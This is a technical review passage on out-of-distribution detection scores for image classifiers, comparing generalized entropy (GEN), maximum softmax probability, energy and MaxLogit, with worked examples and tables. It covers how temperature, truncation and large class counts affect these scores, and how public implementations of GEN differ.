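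The sensitivity also makes the score vulnerable to noise. Dawid and Musio explain that when statisticians fit a model by minimizing a scoring rule, bounded curvature near zero helps limit the damage a single bad observation can do. The Brier rule has bounded curvature, but the logarithmic rule does not. GEN's curvature grows even faster near zero than the logarithmic rule's, so small random changes in tiny probabilities can noticeably alter the score. Liu and colleagues therefore sum over only the M largest probabilities.

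The curvature formula also shows why γ should not exceed 1. The last bracket approaches 1 − γ as p approaches 0, so for γ above 1 the curvature is positive near p = 0 and p = 1, and the function is no longer concave. With γ = 2, for example, one class with probability 0.01 contributes 0.000098, but two classes with probability 0.005 contribute only 0.000050 together. Spreading the probability more widely would therefore make the image look more in-distribution.

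As γ approaches 0, every nonzero term [p_j(1 − p_j)]^γ approaches 1, but the terms still differ slightly. Each is close to 1 + γ log[p_j(1 − p_j)], so the ranking of inputs approaches the ranking by sum_j log[p_j(1 − p_j)]. Halving a small probability then lowers the entropy by almost the same amount whether it falls from 0.02 to 0.01 or from 0.000002 to 0.000001.

### Two predictions with the same top probability

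A classifier with 100 classes could make two predictions that both give the top class a probability of 0.99. In case A, one other class has the remaining 0.01. In case B, the other 99 classes share it equally, at about 0.0001 each.

| Measure | A | B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| G_1 | 0.0198 | 0.0199 | 1.005 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.056 | 0.102 | 1.8 |
| G_1/2 | 0.199 | 1.094 | 5.5 |
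| G_0.1 | 1.26 | 40.1 | 32 |

For case A, G_0.1 is two terms of 0.630. For case B, it is one term of 0.630 and 99 terms of 0.3985.

MSP cannot separate the two cases, while all the entropies rank B as less ID-like. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so the size of the gap between A and B matters only when other images are included. Shannon entropy gives B about the same value as a prediction that splits its probability 0.979 to 0.021 between two classes. With G_0.1, no two-class split comes close to B, since such a split reaches at most 1.74, when each class has probability 0.5.

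GEN can therefore rate a 99% confident prediction as more OOD-like than an even split between two classes. As with Shannon entropy, this helps only if the classifier tends to spread probability over more classes for unknown objects than for known ones.

The comparison with an exact toss-up is somewhat artificial, because softmax never outputs an exact zero. If each of the other 98 classes had a probability of one in a million, G_0.1 would rise from 1.74 to about 26, and most of that value would come from classes whose combined probability is about 0.0001. When γ is this small, the sizes of the small probabilities can matter more than how probability is split between the top classes.

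### The algorithm and its implementations

In code, GEN takes only a few lines:

```
function GEN(z, gamma = 0.1, M = 100):
    p = softmax(z)
    top = the M largest entries of p
    return -sum((t * (1 - t))^gamma for t in top)
```

If the classifier returns probabilities, the softmax step drops out. If there are fewer than M classes, the sum includes all of them.

Computing the score adds negligible computation. Softmax requires C exponentials, a full sort takes on the order of C log C steps, and the sum requires M powers. For 1,000 classes, that is thousands of simple operations. By comparison, the final linear layer of ViT-B/16 alone performs 768,000 multiplications, one per feature-class pair.

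Public implementations compute the score differently. oodeel's *Generalized Entropy*, a demonstration notebook, omits the minus sign from the sum, so a higher value means the input is more OOD-like. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gen* shows the same sign and no setting for M. cleanlab, a library for finding problems in datasets, keeps the 100 largest probabilities and rescales the result.

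| Implementation | Returned value | Classes in the sum | More ID-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | −sum | M largest, 100 by default | higher |
| cleanlab | 1 − sum/M | M largest, 100 by default | higher |
| oodeel | sum | k largest | lower |
| pytorch-ood | sum | all | lower |

Mistaking the sign turns an AUROC of 90% into 10%, which is easy to notice, but other differences between libraries are less obvious. pytorch-ood raises every probability below 0.0000001 to that value before computing the sum, so each such class contributes 0.20. With 1,000 classes, even a one-hot prediction has a sum of about 200, whereas the formula gives zero. A threshold chosen with one library therefore won't work in another.

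cleanlab's code contains a more serious discrepancy. Its documentation asks for predicted probabilities, but its GEN option applies softmax to whatever the user supplies. Applying softmax a second time makes the vector nearly uniform, because the exponentials of numbers between 0 and 1 all lie between 1 and 2.72. In the example above, the top probability falls from 0.99 to 0.026. Cases A and B then both score about 0.370, with a difference of less than one ten-millionth, so the sensitivity that motivates GEN is gone. Supplying logits instead would give the intended ranking, provided the user also turns off the library's default adjustment of the probabilities.

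### What the derivation proves and what it assumes

The derivation proves that −G_γ, summed over all classes, ranks predictions by their distance from uniform, but the proof does not apply to the truncated sum. With 1,000 classes and M = 100, a prediction spread evenly over all classes has a truncated sum of 50.1. One spread evenly over just 100 classes, with practically nothing on the rest, has a sum of 63.0, the largest possible. GEN therefore rates the uniform prediction as more ID-like, whereas MSP and Shannon entropy give the opposite order.

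Such flat predictions may be rare, but their scores are not unusual. In Liu and colleagues' plots for Swin, a vision transformer, GEN scores run from about −60 to −40, and a completely uniform prediction would score −50.1. With the default settings, "distance from uniform" therefore explains the motivation for the score but doesn't describe exactly what it measures.

The link between this distance and familiarity is an assumption based on training losses that favour one-hot predictions. Liu and colleagues list cross-entropy, squared error, focal loss and label smoothing as examples.

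Label smoothing fits only loosely. It trains the network toward a target that moves a little probability from the correct class to all the classes equally. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. A network that matched this target exactly would have a GEN sum of 40.2 on a familiar image, almost the same as case B. A large sum therefore indicates novelty only if it is larger than the sums the same network produces for known classes. A threshold set on ID images makes that comparison.

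The forecasting interpretation does not hold for unfamiliar images, because no probability vector over the known classes is correct for them. If a network gives an unknown object the same probabilities as a typical image of a known class, GEN accepts the object as in-distribution at any γ.

### Testing γ from 0.1 to 0.9

Liu and colleagues tested γ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, keeping M at 100. They used classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and four OOD sets: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. On Swin and on BiT, a large convolutional network, lower values of γ gave better AUROC and FPR95 on average.

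Liu and colleagues repeated the test on four more networks, the convolutional RepVGG and ResNet-50-D and the transformers ViT and DeiT. They report that on these networks a larger γ "barely improves" AUROC, and likewise FPR95. They present all these results as bar charts, without a table of values.

At γ = 0.9, GEN is close to DOCTOR's sum of squares, restricted to the top 100 classes. Low values of γ give more weight to small probabilities, and their advantage on Swin and BiT suggests that this extra weight is useful there. But 0.1 was the lowest value tested, so the best value could be lower. The best γ may also depend on M, since including more classes adds more of the tiny probabilities that a small γ magnifies.

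Liu and colleagues chose γ and M using the same four OOD sets on which they reported their main results, which could favour GEN. They acknowledge that this way of evaluating detectors does not suit real applications. As a check, they kept γ = 0.1 and M = 100 and tested GEN on SUN and Places, two sets of scene photographs they had not used to choose the settings. GEN still had a higher average AUROC than MSP, MaxLogit, energy and GradNorm, but they did not include Shannon entropy, the closest alternative, in this check.

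## What do energy and maximum-logit scores use that probabilities leave out?

Energy and MaxLogit depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Two images can therefore have identical class probabilities and very different energies. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection", which introduced the energy score, attributes energy's advantage over MSP to this level, but its own results and later ones suggest that much of the advantage has other causes.

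### The constant that softmax cancels

MaxLogit is the largest logit. The energy score is the log-sum-exp of all the logits:

LSE(z) = log sum_j exp(z_j)

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of softmax by e^c, so the probabilities stay the same, but the MaxLogit and energy scores both rise by c.

The logits (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) differ by 8 in every entry. They give the same probabilities, about 0.99991, 0.00005 and 0.00005, but their energies are 10.0001 and 2.0001. Because the same probabilities can come from logits with different energies, a user who sees only the probabilities cannot compute the energy, however many decimals the classifier returns.

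The constant can differ from image to image, so losing it can change how the images are ranked. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes it as an extra degree of freedom in softmax, c(x), which can take any value for each input x.

The constant is also the only thing missing. Since log p_j = z_j − LSE, the probabilities fix every difference between two logits. Averaging this equation over all C classes and rearranging it gives

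LSE = (mean of z_j) − (mean of log p_j)

The second term can be calculated from the probabilities, so they leave out only the mean logit. In the example, the second term contributes 6.67 to both energies, while the mean logits are 3.33 and −4.67.

MaxLogit and energy usually behave alike. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that this is because log-sum-exp (LSE) is a smooth approximation of the maximum. LSE lies between MaxLogit and MaxLogit + log C, where C is the number of classes. The difference is at most 2.3 with ten classes but can reach 6.9 with 1,000, so hundreds of minor classes can together shift the energy noticeably.

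### Energy compared with MSP

Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives

log MSP = MaxLogit − LSE

Liu, Owens and colleagues base their case against MSP on this identity in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). Familiar images tend to have a higher MaxLogit and a higher energy than unfamiliar ones. MSP depends on the difference between the two scores, so the part they share cancels, even though it could have helped to tell the images apart.

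The paper illustrates the point with two images and a WideResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. One image is from CIFAR-10, and the other, which is OOD, is from SVHN. The softmax confidence is 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image. Their energies are −11.19 and −7.11 in the paper's sign convention, where lower means more ID-like, or 11.19 and 7.11 with the sign used here.

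The gap between these two images is wider in energy than in MSP, but MSP also ranks them correctly, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on ranking. The pair illustrates the cancellation, but showing that it causes errors requires a comparison on whole test sets.

Liu, Owens and colleagues made that comparison on six OOD sets. The table gives average AUROC, then average FPR95, in percent.

| Known classes | MSP | ODIN | Energy |
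|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.90 / 51.04 | 91.09 / 35.71 | 91.88 / 33.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.53 / 80.41 | 77.43 / 74.64 | 79.56 / 73.60 |

The energy score cut FPR95 relative to MSP by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 on CIFAR-100. It raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only one point, and its AUROC was lower than MSP's on two of the six test sets, Textures (85.2% against 88.5%) and SVHN (91.0% against 91.9%).

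ODIN's final score is an MSP, so the mean logit cancels there too. Yet ODIN achieved 15 of energy's 18 points of improvement over MSP on CIFAR-10 and 6 of its 7 on CIFAR-100. ODIN also uses gradients and tuned settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mean logit. Still, a score can evidently achieve most of energy's improvement without using the mean logit.

Energy's advantage in these 2020 results does not carry over to every network. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and also averaged over six OOD sets, three of them different from the earlier ones. Energy's FPR95 was 48.3%, much worse than MSP's 37.2%, while their AUROCs were almost equal at 90.0% and 89.8%.

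### Energy as a probability density

Energy is also attractive in theory because it can look like an estimate of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the training images. An image with a low p(x) is unusual by definition.

The idea comes from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They reinterpret the logits as defining a joint density over images and labels:

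p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the density integrate to one over all possible images. Summing over the labels gives

p(x) = sum_y exp(z_y(x)) / Z

so log p(x) = LSE(z(x)) − log Z. Nobody can compute Z for realistic images, but it is the same for all of them, so ranking images by energy is the same as ranking them by this density. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives back the usual softmax probabilities.

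But ordinary training never tests whether this density is right. The cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same c(x) to every logit of an image multiplies the supposed density by e^c(x) without changing the loss or accuracy. Infinitely many densities, including absurd ones, therefore fit the training data equally well. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) proves that energy need not reflect the log-likelihood.

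Liu, Owens and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that cross-entropy training nevertheless raises the energy score of training images, because each step pushes the correct class's logit up and the others down. The pushes are proportional to 1 − p_y for the correct class and −p_j for each other class. For probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with the first class correct, they are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. If the step acted directly on the logits, LSE would change in proportion to the probability-weighted average of these pushes, which is +0.14, so the energy score would rise, as they argue. If the second class were correct, the average would be −0.16 and the energy score would fall.

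In both cases the pushes sum to zero, so they leave the mean logit unchanged. The energy rises only because the probabilities become more concentrated, which a probability-only score can also detect. Real training steps change weights that all images share, so the mean logit may drift, but nothing in the loss makes it drift in a useful direction or lowers the energy of images outside the training set.

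Grathwohl and colleagues had to train specifically for a meaningful density. In addition to minimizing cross-entropy, their method raises the LSE of training images and lowers that of images sampled from the model. They trained such a network on CIFAR-10 and compared its density with its MSP as OOD scores. The density had a lower AUROC on all four test sets, including SVHN (67% against 89% for MSP) and CIFAR-100 (67% against 87%).

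Liu, Owens and colleagues report AUROCs of 91% and 87% on the same two sets for the energy of an ordinary classifier. The networks differ, but this score, which isn't guaranteed to track density, had higher AUROCs than the one trained as a density. Energy's success on ordinary classifiers therefore probably doesn't come from estimating the density of images well.

LSE can be interpreted in terms of density under stricter conditions. Burapacheep and Li scale every feature vector to length one and model each class with a density that falls off exponentially away from a mean direction. If the features follow this model and all classes are equally common, LSE at the training temperature equals the log density of the features plus a constant. Their network had a far-OOD FPR95 of 15.3% on ImageNet, against 38.4% for energy on an ordinary ResNet-50. Much of that improvement may come from the training,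 since CIDER, which uses similar training but a nearest-neighbour score, reached 24.2%. Both methods require a new network, so neither helps someone who has only an existing classifier.

### What GEN becomes when γ is very small

GEN cannot use the mean logit, but a version of the energy score does appear inside it. For small γ, each of its terms is close to 1 + γ log[p(1 − p)]. Summing over the M largest probabilities, changing the sign and writing log p_j as z_j − LSE gives

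−G_γ ≈ −M + γ [M·LSE − sum of the top M logits − sum of log(1 − p_j)]

Here, LSE is computed over all C classes, while both sums run over the top M. If we ignore the last sum, GEN ranks images by how far LSE lies above the average of the top M logits. This resembles an energy score measured relative to that average instead of zero. Adding c to every logit raises both LSE and the average by c, so their difference stays the same, as it must for a score computed from softmax probabilities.

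The last sum matters only when the top class is nearly certain. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives one class a logit of 9 and every other class a logit of 0. With M = 100, the first two terms in the bracket come to about 903 and the last sum to about 2.

This approximation becomes exact only as γ approaches 0, and it is rough at GEN's default of γ = 0.1. For a class with p = 0.0001, the exact term is 0.398 and the approximation is 0.079. At γ = 0.01, they are 0.912 and 0.908. The approximation also exaggerates GEN's response to tiny probabilities. At the default γ, halving p from 0.0001 to 0.00005 lowers the exact term by 0.027 but the approximate term by 0.069. The formula is therefore useful for understanding what kind of comparison GEN makes, but not for computing the score.

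LogitGap, a score that Liang and colleagues derived differently, makes a similar comparison. It is the largest logit minus the average of the next N − 1 logits. When one class dominates, LSE nearly equals the largest logit, so the main part of GEN's limit is approximately M − 1 times LogitGap with N = M.

LogitGap can be computed from the class probabilities alone, because each difference z_1 − z_j equals log p_1 − log p_j. It therefore discards the absolute size of the logits, just as softmax does, even though the argument for LogitGap is that softmax loses this information. LogitGap instead changes the weight given to the classes below the top one.

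In their CIFAR-10 test, this reweighting was more useful than the mean logit. LogitGap had an average AUROC of 90.6% and an FPR95 of 34.9%, better than energy and MaxLogit on both metrics. GEN, at 90.3% and 41.0%, also beat the two logit scores but had a worse FPR95 than MSP. CIFAR-10 has only ten known classes, which is far from the setting GEN was designed for.

### What temperature changes

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T. It is the simplest tool for calibration, which means adjusting a classifier so that, for example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Practitioners choose T using labelled ID images, and it is usually above 1 because classifiers tend to be overconfident.

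Temperature matters for black-box detection because the provider may already have applied temperature scaling. Liu, Lochman and Zach, who proposed GEN, note in their supplement that a developer can build the temperature T into the layer that produces the logits, and that the original logits may then be inaccessible.

Their main paper states that monotone transformations of the logits should leave the AUROC of MSP, MaxLogit and energy unchanged. Dividing the logits by T does leave MaxLogit's AUROC unchanged, but it can change the AUROC of MSP and energy. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that AUROC stays the same when an increasing function is applied to the *score*. But a softmax confidence depends on the whole logit vector, so rescaling the logits can reorder the images.

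*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with the logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 the first has the higher MSP, 0.576 against 0.512. At T = 3 the second has the higher MSP, 0.428 against 0.411. This reversal can't happen with two classes, because MSP then depends only on the gap between the logits, and dividing every gap by T keeps the gaps in the same order.

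The reversal follows a pattern. At a low temperature, MSP depends almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, which is 1 for the first vector and 0.1 for the second. At a high temperature, the approximation exp(z/T) ≈ 1 + z/T gives

MSP ≈ (1/C)·[1 + (MaxLogit − mean logit)/T]

so the average gap to the other classes decides the order. That average is 1 for the first vector and 1.55 for the second. The paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), used a similar expansion to explain why a large T improved its results and why raising T further eventually made no difference. In the limit, MSP ranks images exactly as LogitGap does with all classes included.

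Papers disagree about how often temperature reorders real images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* says it does so for only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, but the measured effects are larger than that suggests. Cacioli varied T on ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and scored each prediction by the difference between its two largest probabilities. The AUROC for telling correct predictions from mistakes fell from 84.1% at T = 1 to 78.4% at T = 30. By contrast, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, found that calibrating the temperature mostly improved this kind of ranking.

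In their supplement, Liu, Lochman and Zach tested five temperatures for OOD detection. The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, each averaged over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O.

| Score | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 89.53 / 38.94 | 90.82 / 34.74 | 91.46 / 32.27 | 87.24 / 61.46 | 84.23 / 69.88 |
| MSP | 77.99 / 78.75 | 81.85 / 69.41 | 87.58 / 43.36 | 88.51 / 37.33 | 88.03 / 37.24 |
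| Energy | 88.48 / 35.03 | 88.70 / 33.82 | 87.81 / 34.96 | 62.34 / 61.23 | 62.43 / 61.67 |
| MaxLogit | 88.42 / 35.34 | 88.42 / 35.34 | 88.42 / 35.34 | 88.42 / 35.34 | 88.42 / 35.34 |

Only MaxLogit stays constant, which contradicts the remark in the main paper. At T = 2, MSP overtakes GEN by more than a point of AUROC and by 24 points of FPR95. Liu, Lochman and Zach describe GEN as relatively insensitive to temperature in AUROC, with some sensitivity in FPR95. That description understates the rise in GEN's FPR95 from 32% to 61%.

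According to the caption, the results are averages over six classifiers, but this appears to be a mistake. The values at T = 1 match those for Swin alone, except that one differs by 0.01. For example, the table gives an AUROC of 87.58% for MSP, but the six-classifier average is 81.55%. The table is therefore evidence about only one network, and the other five may respond differently.

Energy probably collapses at T = 2 because there are so many classes. In the 1,000-class example with one logit of 9 and 999 logits of 0, the top class contributes 8,103 to the sum of exponentials at T = 1, and the others together contribute 999. At T = 2 the top class contributes only 90 while the others still contribute 999, so the energy depends mostly on the others. At very high temperatures, energy ranks images only by their mean logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues also found that raising T made energy less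 effective, and recommended leaving T at 1. At low temperatures, energy approaches MaxLogit, and the two are almost equal in the T = 0.2 column.

These limits allow a rough estimate of how much the mean logit helps detection on Swin. At T = 5, energy ranks inputs almost by their mean logit, though the spread of the logits still has some influence. Its AUROC of 62.4% is better than chance but far below every other score in that column. At any temperature, T·log MSP equals MaxLogit minus the energy at that temperature (T times the LSE of the divided logits). MSP at T = 5 therefore removes this weak signal from MaxLogit, which lowers AUROC by 0.4 points and raises FPR95 by 1.9 points. GEN at T = 1 doesn't use the mean logit and still beats both MaxLogit and MSP at T = 5. Results may differ on other networks, and on ViT, energy was slightly ahead of GEN.

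GEN's own decline has a related cause. At T = 1, LSE stays close to the top logit, so a higher top logit raises the score. As T grows, LSE moves toward the average of all 1,000 logits, and the top logit has less influence. The table shows the effect of raising the top logit in the example from 9 to 11, which should make the image look more familiar and so lower GEN's sum.

| T | GEN sum, top logit 9 | GEN sum, top logit 11 | MSP, top logit 9 | MSP, top logit 11 |
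|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.58 | 33.56 | 0.890 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 49.96 | 49.37 | 0.083 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 50.19 | 50.20 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

At T = 2 the sum still falls, but by less than a tenth as much as before. At T = 5 it rises slightly, so GEN rates the more confident prediction as more OOD-like. This reversal can happen only because the sum includes only 100 classes. An entropy over all 1,000 would always fall when the top logit rises. MSP rates the more confident prediction as less OOD-like at every temperature.

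A T above 1, the usual correction for overconfidence, therefore hurts GEN in these results. However, Liu, Lochman and Zach tested no values between 1 and 2, where a mild correction would lie. A user who knows the provider's T can undo the scaling by raising each probability to the power T and rescaling the results to sum to one, unless the interface has rounded the small probabilities away.

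## What goes wrong with a thousand or more classes, and does truncation fix it?

A large number of classes causes two problems. Similar known classes split the probability between them, so a familiar image can have a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hundreds of tiny probabilities can also dominate a score that uses a small γ. GEN's truncation, which keeps only the M largest probabilities, is meant to address the second problem, and it helps on most of the networks that Liu and colleagues tested. With truncation, however, GEN no longer measures distance from the uniform vector.

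### Similar classes share the probability

ImageNet-1K includes more than 100 breeds of dog, some hard to tell apart. If a classifier recognises a husky but can't rule out a malamute, it splits the probability between them. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argue in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2022) that low confidence then reflects the difficulty of naming the exact class, not an unfamiliar image. CIFAR-10's ten classes hardly overlap, so the problem barely shows there.

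Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one or more similar classes a logit of 10 and all the others a logit of 0. The table shows the scores, with GEN at its default settings.

| Classes with a logit of 10 | MSP | Shannon entropy | GEN sum | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.48 | 37.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.489 | 0.94 | 35.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 1.71 | 33.9 | 10 |

MSP and Shannon entropy make the image look less familiar as more classes share the top logit. MaxLogit stays the same, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. GEN's sum falls, so the five-way split gets the most ID-like score. Each extra high logit lowers the probabilities of all the low classes, and with γ = 0.1 this reduces the sum more than splitting the top probability increases it. GEN therefore largely avoids this problem, but it would also accept an unknown breed that produced the same five-way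 split.

The early results seemed to support MaxLogit. In the 2019 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report nearly equal AUROCs on CIFAR-10, 90.1% for MSP and 90.2% for MaxLogit. They found larger gaps with a ResNet-50, averaging over five OOD sets. On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC was 84.6% for MSP and 87.2% for MaxLogit. On Places365, which has 365 scene classes, it was 76.0% for MSP and 85.8% for MaxLogit.

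Splitting probability among similar classes doesn't easily explain the pattern of these gains, though. About half of the average gain on Places365 came from one OOD set of computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. With the same familiar images, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64% when the OOD set was photographs of 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene.

MaxLogit's advantage has not held up on newer networks either. It had a higher average AUROC than MSP on only three of Liu and colleagues' six ImageNet classifiers. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports averages of 82.0% for MSP and 80.8% for MaxLogit across 11 ImageNet classifiers.

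### Grouping the classes

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) measured the effect of the number of classes more directly. They trained a ResNet on random subsets of ImageNet's classes, with 700 images per class, and tested MSP on four OOD sets. The average FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000.

This experiment shows how badly MSP can scale, but it doesn't isolate the cause. A random set of 50 classes contains few similar pairs, so adding classes also adds similar pairs, which could lower the classifier's confidence on familiar images. With 1,000 classes, an unfamiliar image also has more known classes to resemble, which could raise the classifier's confidence on it. Either change would raise FPR95.

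Huang and Li addressed this by dividing the classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and computing a separate softmax within each group. Each group has an extra category called "others". For a training photograph of a husky, the correct answer is "husky" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. At test time, the score is the negative of the smallest "others" probability across the groups.

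If five breeds each get a probability of 0.19 within the animal group, "others" gets only 0.05, so the image counts as familiar even though no breed has a high probability. An unfamiliar object should get a high "others" probability in all eight groups.

The average FPR95 fell to 40.0%, compared with 77.0% for MSP and 54.3% for KL Matching, the best older method tested. Classification accuracy hardly changed, at 75.2%. But KL Matching was better on Textures, and even a random assignment of classes to groups beat MSP on three of the four OOD sets. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from training the "others" outputs, whatever the groups contain.

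MOS is now mainly of historical interest for black-box detection, because the provider has to retrain at least the last layer of the network. A user who knows which classes are similar could add up their probabilities without retraining. However, the group totals would still sum to one, so a dog of an unknown breed would be counted as a dog rather than flagged as out-of-distribution.

### How the tail takes over the sum

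Small probabilities cause a problem only for scores that magnify them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 classes each have a probability of 0.000001 for one image and 0.000002 for another. The table gives the total contribution of these 900 classes.

| Measure | 900 classes at 0.000001 | 900 classes at 0.000002 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| G_0.1 | 226.1 | 242.3 | 16.2 |
| G_1/2 | 0.900 | 1.273 | 0.373 |
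| Shannon entropy | 0.0124 | 0.0236 | 0.0112 |
| G_1 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 |

The 900 classes hold less than 0.2% of the probability in both cases, but with γ = 0.1 the two sums differ by 16.2, even though no single class can add more than 0.871. Changing the top two probabilities from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.6 and 0.4 adds only 0.38. The full sum would therefore respond much more to changes in the 900 small probabilities, which do not affect MSP, than to a large drop in MSP.

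Liu and colleagues warn that, as the number of classes grows, random variation in the tail can change how the score ranks predictions. But this variation alone would have a limited effect. If half of the 900 probabilities doubled and the other half halved, G_0.1 would rise only from 226.1 to 226.6, because the changes would nearly cancel.

The large shift of 16.2 arises only when the tail probabilities move together. This can easily happen because the last layer computes all the logits from the same features, so a change in the features can move hundreds of logits up or down relative to the top one. Only experiments can show whether such a shift is noise or a useful sign of novelty.

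### Keeping the 100 largest probabilities

Truncation removes the 900 smallest terms from the sum, so those classes can affect the score only by reducing the probability left for the top 100. If the extra 0.0009 in the example came from a top class at 0.99, the truncated sum would change by about 0.005 instead of 16.2.

Liu and colleagues tested ten values of M from 2 to 1,000 on their six ImageNet classifiers, with γ fixed at 0.1. Including more classes made detection worse on most of the networks, with the exception of ViT. They concluded that M = 100 generally works well. The results are presented as line charts, so the size of the improvement is hard to state exactly.

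The results don't show how to choose M for a different number of classes. Liu and colleagues describe their choice both as 100 classes and as about 10% of the classes, which are the same when there are 1,000. With 100 classes, keeping 100 would mean no truncation, while keeping 10% would leave ten. With 10,000 classes, the first rule would keep 100 and the second would keep 1,000.

A second piece of evidence comes from LogitGap, a score based on the gap between the top logit and the next N − 1. Liang and colleagues found that the logits of the least likely classes overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images. They tested different values of N with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, using 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes. FPR95 got worse when N was very small or very large, and was fairly stable when N was between 20% and 50% of the classes.

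These results support dropping the tail, but not GEN's exact rule. LogitGap's best range is a larger share of the classes than GEN's 10%, but a smaller number of them, 20 to 50 compared with GEN's 100. A user could tune N without real OOD images, as Liang and colleagues did using up to 100 ID images and artificial outliers made by mixing the images' features and adding noise. On the full ImageNet, tuning raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 79.2% with N fixed at 20% of the classes to 79.4%.

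Even after truncation, small probabilities make up most of GEN's score. Scores on the Swin network are around −50, so the 100 terms average about 0.5 in magnitude. With γ = 0.1, a class contributes 0.5 when its probability is about 0.001. The ten largest probabilities together can add at most 7.9, so most of the Swin score comes from the classes ranked from about 11th to 100th, well below any that a person would consider plausible.

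### Energy also improves with fewer logits

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with energy, computing the log-sum-exp from only the M largest logits. As M increased, AUROC fell and FPR95 rose on most of the networks, again with the exception of ViT. This score is MaxLogit when M = 1 and ordinary energy when M = 1,000, so their main results include exact numbers for both ends of each curve. The table shows averages over four OOD sets.

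| Network | AUROC: top logit only / all 1,000 | FPR95: top logit only / all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| BiT | 78.44 / 77.44 | 80.19 / 81.80 |
| DeiT | 76.77 / 72.81 | 64.37 / 69.88 |
| RepVGG | 77.47 / 76.29 | 73.55 / 79.11 |
| ResNet-50-D | 75.47 / 71.25 | 69.28 / 78.01 |
| Swin | 88.42 / 87.81 | 35.34 / 34.96 |
| ViT | 94.56 / 94.89 | 24.34 / 22.54 |

Using all the logits lowers AUROC on five networks, by between 0.6 and 4.2 points. On Swin, however, it slightly improves FPR95.

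Liu and colleagues suggest that the smallest logits introduce noise, which may be especially harmful when there are many similar classes. The tail may hurt energy for another reason. Liang and colleagues report that unfamiliar images tend to have higher logits for the classes the model does *not* predict. Raising those logits raises the energy, which makes the image look more familiar. The tail could therefore contain information about novelty that energy treats as a sign of familiarity.

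For example, with one logit of 9 and 999 logits of 0, the energy is 9.12. If the 999 lower logits all rise to 1, the energy rises to 9.29. When the energy is computed from only the 100 largest logits, the same change raises it from 9.01 to 9.03.

In GEN, higher tail logits make an image look *less* familiar, which is the right direction if Liang and colleagues' pattern holds. Truncation may therefore help GEN and the energy score for different reasons, so the energy results are only weak evidence that the tail is noise.

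### What truncation costs in theory

A complete generalized entropy always rises when the probability becomes more evenly spread, but the truncated sum may not. The table shows what happens when different numbers of a classifier's 1,000 classes share all the probability equally, with γ = 0.1.

| Classes sharing the probability | Sum over all classes | Sum over the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
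| 100 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| 200 | 117.7 | 58.8 |
| 500 | 268.5 | 53.7 |
| 1,000 | 501.1 | 50.1 |

The truncated sum peaks at 100 classes and then falls, so beyond that point GEN rates the more even prediction as more ID-like.

The sum over the top 100 classes can fall when probability moves across the cut-off, even if the prediction becomes more even. For example, moving a little probability from the 50th class to the 500th shrinks the 50th class's term, but the sum leaves out the matching growth in the 500th class's term. If the probability outside the top 100 stays fixed, spreading the rest more evenly within the top 100 still raises the sum. GEN therefore measures how evenly the probability is spread among the leading classes, but not how far the prediction is from uniform over all the classes.

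This matters little unless the classifier puts a lot of probability on classes outside the top 100, for example after temperature scaling with a high T. A user can check by adding up the top 100 probabilities for some ordinary images.

### Beyond 1,000 classes

GEN has no established test record above 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues tested classifiers with up to 1,000 classes, as did Lee and Kang in October 2026, who used 11 ImageNet-1K classifiers and six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100.

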